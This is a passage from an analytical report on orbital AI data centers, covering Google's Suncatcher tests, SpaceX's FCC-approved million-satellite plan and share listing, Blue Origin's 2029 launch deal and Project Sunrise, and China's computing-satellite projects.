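If the TPUs hold up, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027. Stanciuc reports that they will produce more power than the first and test laser links between satellites. They are also meant to share machine-learning work over those links, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025).

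This would fill the biggest gap in Google's bench test, which did not involve aiming at a moving satellite. Google would also learn how accurately it can hold two satellites in position and how much propellant that takes.

The speed of the link will be the most important result. Going by the calculations of Troch and colleagues, a link that matched the bench test's 800 gigabits per second would be fast enough to split inference between the two satellites, but training would need a much faster one.

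Even if the link proved fast, the full formation would remain untested. Each satellite in Google's 81-satellite example has several close neighbors to avoid, while a satellite in a pair has only one. A pair also has no other route for its data if the link fails.

Google expects later satellites to carry dozens of TPUs each. It is also considering a custom design roughly as long as a soccer field, according to the New York Times reporting in Maxwell. Such a satellite would be about 100 meters long, the same as the smallest distance between neighbors in the 81-satellite example. Google would have to space the satellites farther apart, which would reduce the bandwidth of the laser links, or use fewer, larger satellites that each do more of the computing on board.

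## SpaceX's own orbital data center plan and its pitch to investors

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers, compared with 81 in Google's example. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites because they use radio, approved part of the plan on November 25 and deferred the rest. Between those dates, SpaceX bought an AI company, rented out its data centers on the ground and sold shares to the public, partly on the promise of computing in orbit.

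### A million satellites

In its application, quoted by Fortune (2026), SpaceX said it wanted the network to "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI". It argued that limits on power, cooling and the grid were holding back data centers on the ground, according to Converge Digest. It called the plan a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the full power of its star. If each satellite matched SpaceX's AI1 design, whose chips use 120 kilowatts on average, a million satellites would provide 120 gigawatts of computing. That is about 127 times the largest data center operating in September 2026, and about one part in three quadrillion of the Sun's output.

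The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the range of altitudes as 500 to 2,000 kilometers. Lasers would connect the satellites to one another and to Starlink, which would carry the data to the ground. In March, SpaceX gave the FCC a sample layout with 998,240 satellites:

| Altitude | Type of orbit | Orbital planes | Satellites per plane | Total |
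|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | About 30° to the equator | 750 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | Sun-synchronous | 22 | 11,131 | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | About 30° to the equator | 750 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | Sun-synchronous | 22 | 11,539 | 253,858 |

In the sun-synchronous planes, satellites would follow one another about 4 kilometers apart.

Half of the satellites would not have constant sunlight. In an orbit tilted 30 degrees, the Sun is never more than about 54 degrees above the orbital plane, but a satellite at 700 kilometers needs an angle of about 64 degrees to avoid the Earth's shadow. It would spend 24 to 36% of each orbit in the dark and need much larger batteries than a Suncatcher satellite. SpaceX may accept this because these satellites pass over low latitudes at all hours, which would reduce delays for users far from the dawn-dusk line.

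SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive rules that normally require an operator to launch half of its satellites within six years and all of them within nine, and to post a bond of up to $5 million. It sought another waiver because the FCC usually considers competing requests for the same frequencies together. SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* (2026) argued that these rules exist to stop operators from hoarding radio spectrum. The company said it would use radio only as a backup for its lasers and would accept interference from others, so it would not keep anyone out. This argument is reasonable for spectrum, but it does not address crowding in orbit.

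### Objections and SpaceX's replies

Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat petitioned the FCC to reject the application, partly because of the risk of collisions. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that its satellites would take up only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The arithmetic is correct, since a tube one kilometer wide around each of the 1,544 orbital planes would fill about 55 million of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers.

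But this is a poor measure of the risk, because a satellite that fails drifts out of its tube. The altitude ranges in the sample layout also overlap by 11 kilometers at two heights. Where a tilted orbit crosses a sun-synchronous one, the satellites would pass each other at more than 8 kilometers per second.

SpaceX's safety record is better evidence. By March it had more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience and only one inactive satellite in orbit. But most Starlink satellites fly at about 550 kilometers or lower, where air resistance brings a dead one down within a few years. At 700 kilometers that can take decades, and at 1,000 kilometers centuries. Even if SpaceX stranded only one satellite for every 20,000 satellite-years, it would strand about 50 a year with a fleet of a million. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China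 AI Race Heats Up* (2026), warns that a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit.

SpaceX says it will first deploy satellites at low altitudes so that faulty ones do not reach the higher orbits. It also says they will carry enough propellant to avoid other satellites and come down at the end of their lives. This matters to Google because a dead satellite from the lower bands would eventually sink through 650 kilometers, where Google wants to fly satellites 100 to 200 meters apart.

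Amazon also argued that a "wall of satellites" would block other companies' launches. SpaceX called this absurd and pointed out that it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without serious limits on launch times. NASA raised similar concerns more mildly and asked for details of the orbits and deployment schedule. It also worried that the lasers could disturb sensitive instruments in space. SpaceX promised to share its schedules and work out ways to avoid interference.

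Astronomers object because satellites reflect sunlight into telescopes and give off infrared light as they shed heat. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, puts the size of each satellite at 70 to 75 meters. SpaceX aims to make them fainter than magnitude 7, just too faint for most people to see without a telescope, but satellites that faint still leave streaks in telescope images. There is no widely accepted limit for infrared light, and SpaceX has offered to help develop one.

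The magnitude 7 brightness goal is voluntary. SpaceX told the FCC that the agency had no authority over brightness, and the FCC agreed that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society replied that no other licensing agency can consider those effects, according to Smith (2026) in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

Pollution from re-entering satellites raises a similar problem. If each satellite lasted five years, as Google assumes for its own, about 550 satellites from a fleet of a million would burn up in the atmosphere each day. SpaceX acknowledges that scientists do not fully understand the effects. It plans to start with far fewer satellites, measure what happens and adjust before expanding. It would also time some re-entries so that researchers could study them.

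Several groups wanted an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act first. SpaceX replied that the law excludes decisions whose effects fall entirely outside the United States, and that other agencies already review its launches. The exclusion fits collisions in orbit well but pollution less well, because particles from burned-up satellites would also spread through the air above the United States. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) relays a Washington Post story in which Earthjustice, an environmental law group, accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental effects.

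Amazon's other main objection was that the application was a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" that would take centuries to complete, according to a CNBC story quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). At Starlink's pace of about 11,000 satellites in seven years, it would take more than 600 years, but SpaceX is counting on Starship to launch much faster. SpaceX also mocked Amazon for missing its own deployment deadline, though Amazon's delays have no bearing on whether SpaceX can build a million satellites. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, publicly mocked Amazon for the same reason in March, eight months before his agency ruled on the application.

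### What the FCC approved

According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), SpaceX requested orbits up to 2,000 kilometers, but the license allows them only up to 1,002 kilometers and grants half of the radio band the company wanted for sending signals to the ground. SpaceX now calls the network Starmind.

The FCC set deadlines after all, but they are much looser than usual. SpaceX has 12 years to launch half of the satellites and 14 to launch all of them. The table shows what each deadline would require if the satellites matched AI1's average computing power and Turyshev's estimate of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, and if each Starship carried 200 tonnes:

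| Deadline | Satellites | Computing power | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 120 kW | Part of one |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | 2,000–3,500 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 10,200–17,700 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | 20,400–35,400 |

These flights do not include replacements for satellites that wear out. If each satellite lasts five years, keeping a million in orbit would take another 11 to 19 flights a day.

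The first 100,000 satellites would weigh more than 400,000 tonnes. That exceeds the 370,000 tonnes at which Google's researchers expect the launch price to reach $200 per kilogram. So SpaceX's own fleet could provide the launch volume that Google's forecast requires, but SpaceX would not have to pass the savings on to Google.

Newsweek notes that the license does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million satellites. SpaceX must report twice a year how many it has deployed and how many it has taken out of service. *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reported on December 7 that opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the decision.

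Smith cites the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, which lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centers. Five are American and need FCC approval, which only SpaceX has.

### How SpaceX became an AI company

In February 2026, within weeks of the application, SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and AI models. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

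Before SpaceX bought xAI, it had little reason to compete with Google, which had invested in SpaceX and provided ground stations for Starlink. The purchase gave SpaceX models that compete with Google's Gemini and large data centers whose computing power it could rent out, as Google's cloud business does. SpaceX later bought Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, after securing an option to pay $60 billion for it, as To Vima reported in May. xAI also needs computing power for its own models, which makes it a customer for SpaceX's orbital data centers and gives SpaceX another reason to launch its own satellites before Google's when launches are scarce.

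SpaceX's first big computing customer, though, was Anthropic, an xAI competitor that makes the Claude models. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent 300 megawatts of ground-based capacity with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Matching that capacity in orbit would take about 2,500 satellites like AI1.

Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for May and June 2026, according to the prospectus, as quoted in the forum thread *SpaceX S-1*, started by cachecow. The 35 months at full price add up to almost $44 billion. Spread over 220,000 chips, the full monthly fee is about $5,700 per chip a month, but the contract also covers capacity at a second data center, Colossus 2, so the price per chip is probably lower.

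Anthropic's stated interest in several gigawatts of orbital capacity does not appear to commit it to anything, because neither company announced an order, price or date. Two gigawatts would require about 16,700 satellites like AI1, more than there are in the Starlink network. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, so it benefited from naming a possible customer even without an order.

### The prospectus and the listing

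SpaceX published its prospectus on May 20. In it, the company put the total market for its businesses at $28.5 trillion a year, including $26.5 trillion for AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

Most of that AI market is software for businesses. The Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* mentions a projected $1 trillion market for orbital computing. If that is part of the AI total, it makes up less than 4%, even though To Vima described orbital computing as the center of SpaceX's pitch.

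SpaceX described its prospects very differently to regulators and to investors:

- In its January request for waivers, it told the FCC that the benefits were "foreseeable rather than speculative".
- In March, it told the FCC that solar-powered orbital data centers were the most cost-effective way to build computing infrastructure.
- In a draft of the prospectus, it told investors that orbital computing relied on "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

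The warning contradicts SpaceX's statements to the FCC, which presented the cost advantage as a fact. It does not prove that SpaceX's managers doubt the plan, because US law requires companies to list their risks and lawyers write these warnings broadly to protect against lawsuits.

SpaceX's spending figures mostly cover ground-based infrastructure. The company had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, mainly from Starlink, and an operating loss of $2.58 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $7.72 billion, or 76% of its capital spending, on AI infrastructure and data centers, the Futurum Group reports.

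SpaceX filed an updated preliminary prospectus on June 3 and opened a website for investors the next day, according to its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026). It disclosed the Google computing contract on June 5, and its shares began trading about a week later. The share sale raised about $75 billion and valued the company at nearly $1.8 trillion.

Even that much money would pay for only a small part of Starmind. In Forethought's model, one gigawatt in orbit costs $35 billion, including chips, if launch costs $100 per kilogram. At that rate, $75 billion would buy about 2.1 gigawatts, or 18,000 satellites, which is less than 2% of the planned million. All million would cost about $4.2 trillion, not counting replacements.

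SpaceX's ground-based AI business has grown quickly since the company's listing. Third-quarter revenue more than doubled to $14.6 billion, and SpaceX made its first profit as a public company (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). AI brought in $7.6 billion of the revenue, more than Starlink. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth to computing leases, Cursor and Grok. Anthropic's fee is $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the AI revenue.

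SpaceX has made much less progress on the plan in orbit. Starship has carried Starlink satellites and returned an upper stage to the launch site, but no Starmind satellite is known to be operating. SpaceX shares rose only 1.3% on the day of the FCC's approval, to $127.44, still below the offering price.

### Will space be the cheapest place for AI by 2029?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to put AI "within two years, maybe three, three at the latest", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. For the prediction to come true, putting AI in space would have to be cheaper than putting it anywhere on Earth by January 2029, so launching a few working satellites by then would not be enough.

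The FCC's 2033 deadline for the first satellite is weak evidence against Musk, since SpaceX can launch sooner. Stronger evidence is that SpaceX could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on the ground in 2027, as Musk said in the autumn, according to an EconoTimes headline. That is as much computing as 83,000 satellites like AI1. A company that expected orbit to become cheaper a year or two later would have some reason to hold back on buildings meant to last 20 years. But customers are paying for computing now, and the early income may justify the buildings anyway.

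Forethought's model offers the best support for Musk. In it, orbital data centers are 5 to 7% cheaper than the two cheapest options on the ground if launch costs $100 per kilogram. To reach that launch cost, SpaceX would have to fly both stages of each Starship about ten times, and it has yet to refly an upper stage. This reuse would have to be routine within about two years, while SpaceX also mass-produces satellites with lighter radiators than anyone has flown at this scale. Forethought expects orbit to become competitive between 2029 and 2031 if Starship stays on schedule, a range that begins just after Musk's deadline.

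BCG puts the cost in orbit at 2.5 to 3 times the cost on the ground, which is much further from Musk's view. Musk's date is therefore possible only if nearly everything goes right, and one wrong assumption could erase a saving of 5 to 7%.

Even if Musk is right and space becomes the cheapest place for SpaceX's AI by 2029, the ground could still be cheaper for Google's. Google's launch price would include SpaceX's profit and might still be about $370 per kilogram, at least twice the price at which orbit breaks even in Forethought's model.

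## Google's contract with Blue Origin for a 2029 launch

On November 19, 2026, Google and Blue Origin announced that a New Glenn rocket would launch several Suncatcher satellites in the first quarter of 2029. New Glenn is large enough to carry a small group at once, but at the time it had flown only three times and was out of service. Blue Origin also wants to build its own orbital data centers, which makes it the second competitor Google has hired.

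### What the companies announced

Blue Origin calls the deal a launch services agreement. According to Reuters, it covers Google's first heavy-lift flight dedicated to Suncatcher, and each satellite will have about the computing capacity of one server rack in an ordinary data center. EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026) adds that the satellites will go to a sun-synchronous orbit.

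Jordan Charles, who runs Blue Origin's New Glenn program, said the companies would examine computing in space and how it could expand the space economy. Travis Beals of Google called the dedicated launch a milestone. Neither remark explains why Google chose New Glenn.

Blue Origin did not disclose the price or the number of satellites. Press reports don't mention any options, which would let Google buy more flights on terms agreed in advance. Options would be a good indication that Google sees Blue Origin as a long-term supplier rather than needing it for just one launch.

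If a rack draws 100 kilowatts, each satellite needs about a hundred times as much power as the one Google launched in October. On Turyshev's estimate of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, each satellite would weigh 3.4 to 5.9 tonnes. New Glenn can lift 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit, enough for roughly 7 to 13 such satellites, though it can carry less to a near-polar orbit at Google's altitude.

### Room for folded panels

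Computing satellites take up a lot of space in a rocket, even with their solar panels and radiators folded. They travel inside the fairing, a shell at the top of the rocket that protects them from the air on the way up. New Glenn's fairing is seven meters wide, and Blue Origin says it has twice the volume of any commercial five-meter fairing. Nearly all of the extra volume comes from the width, since a circle seven meters across has 1.96 times the area of one five meters across.

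By Turyshev's figures, a 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 560 square meters of solar panels and 250 of radiators. If the solar panels and radiators are each three centimeters thick when folded, including hinges and gaps, those of eight satellites would take up about 194 cubic meters. Packed perfectly, they would fill a cylinder seven meters wide to a height of about five meters, or one five meters wide to a height of about ten. The chips and the rest of each satellite would need more room.

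New Glenn can carry eight of AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird satellites, while a Falcon 9 can carry three, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). The extra room in New Glenn's fairing may not be the only reason, because the rocket can also lift more weight. Blue Origin praised both the rocket's performance and its fairing capacity when it announced AST's launch order.

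A single large launch also suits Google's plan to fly satellites close together, because satellites released from the same rocket start in nearly the same orbit and need little propellant to get into formation. In their reported statements, the companies have not said whether the 2029 satellites will fly in close formation.

### Three flights and an explosion

New Glenn has a short record:

| Date | Event | Result |
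|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | First flight | Reached orbit, but Blue Origin lost the booster |
| November 13, 2025 | Launch of NASA's ESCAPADE Mars mission | Success, and the booster landed |
| April 19, 2026 | Launch of AST's BlueBird 7 | The reused booster landed, but the satellite was lost |
| May 28, 2026 | Engine test before the fourth flight | The rocket exploded on the pad |

Blue Origin traced the April failure to a temperature problem before the upper stage's second burn, which kept one engine from reaching full thrust. On May 22, the FAA accepted the company's report and New Glenn was free to fly again, according to ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure*. The explosion happened six days later, on May 28.

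Blue Origin had bolted the rocket to the pad and fueled it to test its seven main engines. As the engines ignited, a fire broke out at the base, and the rocket exploded moments later. Nobody was reported hurt, and the 48 Amazon satellites due to fly on it were not aboard. The blast destroyed the machine that carries the rocket to the pad and raises it upright, but not the fuel tanks, another booster or three upper stages, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year’s end* (2026).

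In August, Blue Origin said the explosion had started at an engine's main oxygen valve. The company was making a small change to the valve that it could fit to existing engines, according to its *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026). Instead of replacing the destroyed machine, workers will join the rocket's stages horizontally, lift the rocket upright with a crane and then add the satellites, a method Blue Origin was already developing for a larger New Glenn. Dave Limp, the company's chief executive, promised in *New Glenn Return to Flight* (2026) that New Glenn would fly again by the end of 2026.

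By November the company was aiming to launch New Glenn again in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) attributes the new date to a staff memo in which Limp partly blamed summer weather for the delay. Washenko (2026), in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*, also reports that repairs were slow.

A flight in January would leave Blue Origin about two years to prepare for Google's launch. That should be enough to prove that the valve repair works, but the company has repeatedly overestimated how often it would fly. It expected six to eight launches in 2025 and made two. Limp wanted eight to twelve in 2026, according to Pashankar and Ludlow (2026), in *Blue Origin launches New Glenn, suffers issue deploying craft*, and the company made one.

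To launch more often, Blue Origin is building a second pad in Florida for the larger New Glenn, plans more pads after that, and is spending $330 million to expand a factory, which could then produce up to 150 upper stages a year. It has also asked the FAA to raise the limit at its existing pad from 12 flights to 50, and hopes to launch several times a week by the end of the decade (Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads* (2026)).

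Google will need some of that growth because it shares New Glenn with many other customers. Amazon alone has ordered 120 launches, which would take ten years at 12 a year. NASA needs the rocket for Moon landers. The satellite company EnduroSat booked two flights for its customers less than a week after Google's announcement.

The choice of launch site could also cause difficulty. Rockets bound for near-polar orbits usually launch from Vandenberg in California, as the one carrying Google's test satellite did, because they can fly south over open ocean. Blue Origin's proposed site at Vandenberg is undeveloped and still needs a full environmental review. The rocket could launch from Florida, but it may have to curve around populated land, which uses fuel and reduces the weight it can carry.

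### Project Sunrise

Blue Origin applied to the FCC on March 19, 2026, for permission to launch Project Sunrise, a network of up to 51,600 satellites that would work as a data center in space. An FCC notice describes sun-synchronous orbits between 500 and 1,800 kilometers, a range that includes Google's planned altitude of 650 kilometers. The satellites would exchange data by laser and use radio only for tracking and control, according to Particle News. Blue Origin asked the FCC to waive its usual launch deadlines, as SpaceX had done for its own network.

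Blue Origin wrote that Sunrise would serve "the broad artificial intelligence data center market", as quoted in Starlust's *Blue Origin joins SpaceX in the orbital data center race*. Google's cloud business already sells computing to the same customers.

NASA objected to the application in early May. It supports commercial innovation but worried that so many satellites in orbit could endanger its astronauts and science missions (Forrester (2026), in *NASA objects to Blue Origin’s 51,600 satellites*). SatNews' *NASA Objects to Blue Origin’s “Project Sunrise”* (2026) reports that the agency also found the plan technically unclear. NASA noted that it had filed similar comments on other large satellite networks, so the objection is not a sign that Sunrise is unusually dangerous.

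Astronomers also complained that the application lacked details. In comments published by the American Astronomical Society (2026), they warned that Sunrise could undermine decades of federal spending on telescopes and that its effects might be worse than they could estimate from the application.

Sunrise is unlikely to displace Google's 2029 launch. If each of its satellites weighed as much as the 100-kilowatt satellite in Turyshev's estimate, launching them all would take 3,900 to 6,800 New Glenn flights, or 26 to 45 years even at 150 flights a year. The larger New Glenn or smaller satellites could shorten this, but Amazon's order is much more immediate competition for launches.

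### Why Google may have chosen New Glenn

The press reports of the announcement give no reason for Google's choice. Public evidence supports several possible motives, but any link between them and the decision is inference.

Price is a possible reason, but probably not the main one. The Wikipedia article *New Glenn* puts the cost of a launch at $68 million to $110 million, which would be about $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram with a full load of 45 tonnes. A whole Falcon 9 costs about $3,400 per kilogram. Google may have paid more for New Glenn, since those figures predate the shortage of 2026. *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say* (Russell, 2026) reports that SpaceX's competitors, who would benefit from higher prices, want a new way of pricing launches as SpaceX winds down the Falcon 9.

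Even $110 million is about 0.2% of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, so a discount is unlikely to have decided Google's choice. The flight will not make economic sense as a data center at either price. If it carries eight 100-kilowatt satellites that last five years, the launch alone will cost $17,000 to $27,500 per kilowatt per year, compared with $570 to $3,000 for electricity for a data center on the ground.

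Availability is a better explanation. SpaceX had little room for outside customers through 2028, and by 2029 there may be fewer Falcon 9 flights to buy. Other American rockets offered few alternatives. Aviation Week's *The Space Launch Bottleneck* mentions another recent failure of United Launch Alliance's Vulcan, on a flight for Amazon. But New Glenn was grounded too, and Blue Origin had many customers waiting. Google may have secured a firm place in the schedule, but nobody has published evidence that SpaceX couldn't offer one.

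Fairing size may have mattered just as much. A group of satellites that fits on one New Glenn might need two or three Falcon 9 launches. Starship has more room, but it had carried only SpaceX's own satellites when Google announced the contract. New Glenn had already delivered a customer's spacecraft to orbit.

Google also had a clear interest in a second supplier, and it confirmed in May that it was talking to several. New Glenn is a particularly useful backup to SpaceX's rockets because each company builds its own engines. Vulcan would have complemented New Glenn less well, since it uses a version of the same Blue Origin engine whose valve caused the explosion, and Blue Origin had to modify Vulcan's engines as well.

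On its own, SpaceX's rivalry with Google is the weakest explanation for the Blue Origin contract, because Blue Origin is a rival too. SpaceX warned that it might launch its own satellites first, but that was a reason for Google to have two suppliers instead of depending on SpaceX alone.

The most likely explanation is that Google wanted a large rocket and an alternative to SpaceX, and was willing to wait for both.

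### Whether SpaceX can still launch for Google

Press reports mention no clause in the contract that would prevent Google from flying with SpaceX later, and Beals calls this only the "first" heavy-lift launch. Large customers often use several rocket companies. Amazon, for example, booked five different rockets for Leo.

The two smaller satellites planned for 2027 should not need a heavy-lift rocket, so another SpaceX rideshare would be a natural choice. EconoTimes notes that Blue Origin did not explain in its announcement how the 2027 mission relates to the 2029 one.

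Google may even need SpaceX as a backup if New Glenn falls years behind schedule again. Satellites designed to fill New Glenn's seven-meter fairing may not fit in a Falcon 9, and Starship could be the only other American rocket with enough room.

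## China's computing satellites

China had a group of AI computing satellites in orbit nearly six months before Google announced Suncatcher. The best-known Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, processes pictures and measurements gathered in space so that its satellites can send down results instead of raw data, which is a different purpose from Suncatcher's. Its first 12 satellites together have about as much computing power as two or three modern AI chips. Beijing's separate plan for a gigawatt-scale orbital data center is much closer to Google's idea, and the first test satellite for it flew in July 2026.

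### Twelve satellites in two projects

A Long March 2D rocket launched the 12 satellites on May 14, 2025. ADA Space, a company in Chengdu, built them, and Zhejiang Lab, a nonprofit research institute in Hangzhou, leads the Three-Body project. The launch was also the first for ADA Space's own network, Star Compute, according to Qingdao News' *全球首个太空计算星座升空* (2025). *面向天地一体化算力网的类脑智能计算研究现状与展望* (张, 马 and 田, 2025) lists the two as separate plans, giving 2,800 planned satellites for Star Compute and a computing target for Three-Body. Because the 12 satellites belong to both, a total of Chinese projects can easily count them twice.

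何 and 盛 (2025) report that the most powerful of the 12 satellites can perform 744 trillion operations a second (744 TOPS). Together, the satellites reach 5,000 TOPS and store 30 terabytes. Twelve satellites at 744 TOPS each would reach about 8,900 TOPS, so the others are presumably less powerful.

Lasers connect the satellites at up to 100 Gbps, an eighth of the speed Google reached in its bench test. Each laser has to hit a terminal about as wide as a teacup on a satellite up to 1,500 kilometers away. After nearly nine months of testing, the team had linked six satellites, according to the Hangzhou government's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026).

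### What 5,000 TOPS means

How much computing an "operation" represents depends on how many bits each number has. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) as with 16-bit numbers, and some double the rate again with 4-bit whole numbers (INT4). Zhejiang Lab doesn't give a format for its totals, but they are most likely in INT8, because 张 and colleagues rate comparable satellite chips that way.

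Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a rating of 1,979 TOPS in INT8. The table uses it as a yardstick and assumes that Chenguang-1, Beijing's test satellite, is half as fast in INT8 as in INT4:

| Satellites | Published rating | Estimated INT8 rating | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful Three-Body satellite | 744 TOPS | 744 TOPS | 0.4 |
| First 12 Three-Body satellites | 5,000 TOPS | 5,000 TOPS | 2.5 |
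| Chenguang-1 | 25,000 TOPS in INT4 | 12,500 TOPS | 6 |
| Planned Three-Body network of 1,000 | 1,000,000 TOPS | 1,000,000 TOPS | 500 |

A speed of 744 TOPS is high for a satellite but tiny for a data center. 张 and colleagues put earlier onboard computers below 100 TOPS, and Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space* gives about 40 for a Microsoft Copilot+ laptop. Even the full network of 1,000 satellites would have less than half a percent of the computing power of the 110,000 chips that Google rents from SpaceX on the ground, if those chips are at least as fast as an H100.

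The Hangzhou government's February article gives the full network's target as 100 quintillion operations a second. That is probably a mistranslation, because Chinese reports give one quintillion.

### Why process data in orbit

Satellites collect far more data than they can send down. According to 何 and 盛, a Three-Body satellite can contact a ground station for less than ten minutes per orbit. Wang and colleagues describe an imaging satellite that takes 1 to 2 terabytes of pictures a day and has a 220-megabit-per-second radio link. Sending all the pictures would take 10 to 20 hours a day, much longer than the satellite is in contact with the ground.

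Li Chao, the Three-Body project's chief engineer, gives a much higher figure in the Hangzhou government's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). He says one satellite can produce 100 terabytes a day and that more than 3,000 such satellites will be in orbit by 2032. He calculates that processing their data would take about 100,000 servers on the ground. At Wang's data rates, the volume would be 50 to 100 times smaller. Transmission time is short at either rate, whether or not electricity or launch becomes cheaper.

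Zhejiang Lab has reported several results:

- An AI model on two satellites with X-ray detectors classifies gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant space, with 99% accuracy. It cut the data sent down from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes, according to 戴 (2026), in *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转*.
- In November 2025 another model surveyed 189 square kilometers of northwest China and picked out stadiums and bridges under heavy snow.
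- On November 12, 2025, the satellites spotted a fire during routine imaging. The model judged that it was probably burning straw.
- On February 6, 2026, three satellites shared the work of mapping partly frozen water, in a test described by 蒋, 宁 and colleagues (2026), in *三体计算星座*. They passed data between them, ran the model and sent down only the result.

The last test is the most relevant to orbital data centers because it used several satellites as one system. The fire detection is weaker evidence because a single case does not show how often the model misses fires or raises false alarms.

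Wang and colleagues expect AI in space to develop in three stages. Satellites will first process their own data, then networks of them will serve nearby users, and finally tight formations will work as data centers for the whole world. Three-Body is mostly at the first stage, while Suncatcher is aiming for the last.

Adding satellites also benefits the two projects differently. Li Chao expects diminishing returns once the satellites cover the Earth well, and estimates that 1,000 of them could revisit any point about every three minutes. Suncatcher has no such limit, because each new satellite adds computing power that customers could use for anything.

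ADA Space's approach is closer to Google's. Yicai's *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?* reports that the company ran Alibaba's Qwen3 language model on the satellites in November 2025 and completed a task in less than two minutes. In April 2026 the company announced that AI models in orbit had controlled software agents on the ground and passed 19 technical tests. *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026) reports that 2,400 of the company's 2,800 planned satellites would answer questions and the other 400 would train models.

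### Late launches and new hardware

Zhejiang Lab said in May 2025 that it would have more than 50 satellites in orbit by the end of that year, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'Three-Body Computing Constellation' Conquers Limits* (2025). In late July 2026, its control room was tracking only a dozen or so. The lab still plans to have about 100 by 2027, and it now expects to have 1,000 by about 2032, three years earlier than the date 何 and 盛 gave in 2025. The earlier date is hard to reconcile with the lab's progress so far.

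Two more satellites joined the project on July 24, 2026. One carries a GPU from the Chinese company MetaX, according to 汪 and 盛 (2026) in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*. That matters because 张 and colleagues had warned that China's more powerful satellite computers mostly used foreign GPUs, which other countries could withhold. The second satellite runs weather models and could cut forecasting time from hours to minutes.

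ADA Space launched eight more Star Compute satellites on October 14 to try training AI models in orbit and to test a 10-kilowatt-class liquid cooling system with large folding radiators. If the cooling works, it will be more useful evidence for orbital data centers than most earlier results, because Google's satellite can run its chips only in short bursts.

ADA Space wants about 1,000 satellites in commercial service before 2030. With 20 launched by October, it would need to add about 25 a month.

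### Beijing's gigawatt plan

On November 27, 2025, three weeks after Google announced Suncatcher, Beijing's science and technology commission and the managers of the city's Zhongguancun technology district presented a plan for a data center 700 to 800 kilometers up, according to Yicai's *Beijing Institute to Build China’s First Space Computing Center*. The Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology leads the project and, like Google, chose a dawn-dusk orbit.

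The project's size is less clear. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space* (2025) gives a target of more than one gigawatt, but describes the data center due by 2035 as "megawatt-scale", a thousand times smaller. A few megawatts by 2035 would be far more plausible than a gigawatt.

*China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed*, an article in the newsletter China in Space, describes a network of 16 spacecraft. If they shared one gigawatt, each would weigh about 2,100 to 3,700 tonnes by Turyshev's estimate, at least five times as much as the International Space Station. No rocket could launch one in one piece, so the institute is working on assembly in orbit, which Google's researchers chose to avoid.

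The institute has received at least 140 million yuan ($20.5 million), with backing from the computer maker Lenovo and the city government. In April 2026, Orbital Chenguang, a company led by the institute's head, raised an undisclosed amount from investors and announced credit lines of 57.7 billion yuan ($8.45 billion) from 12 banks.

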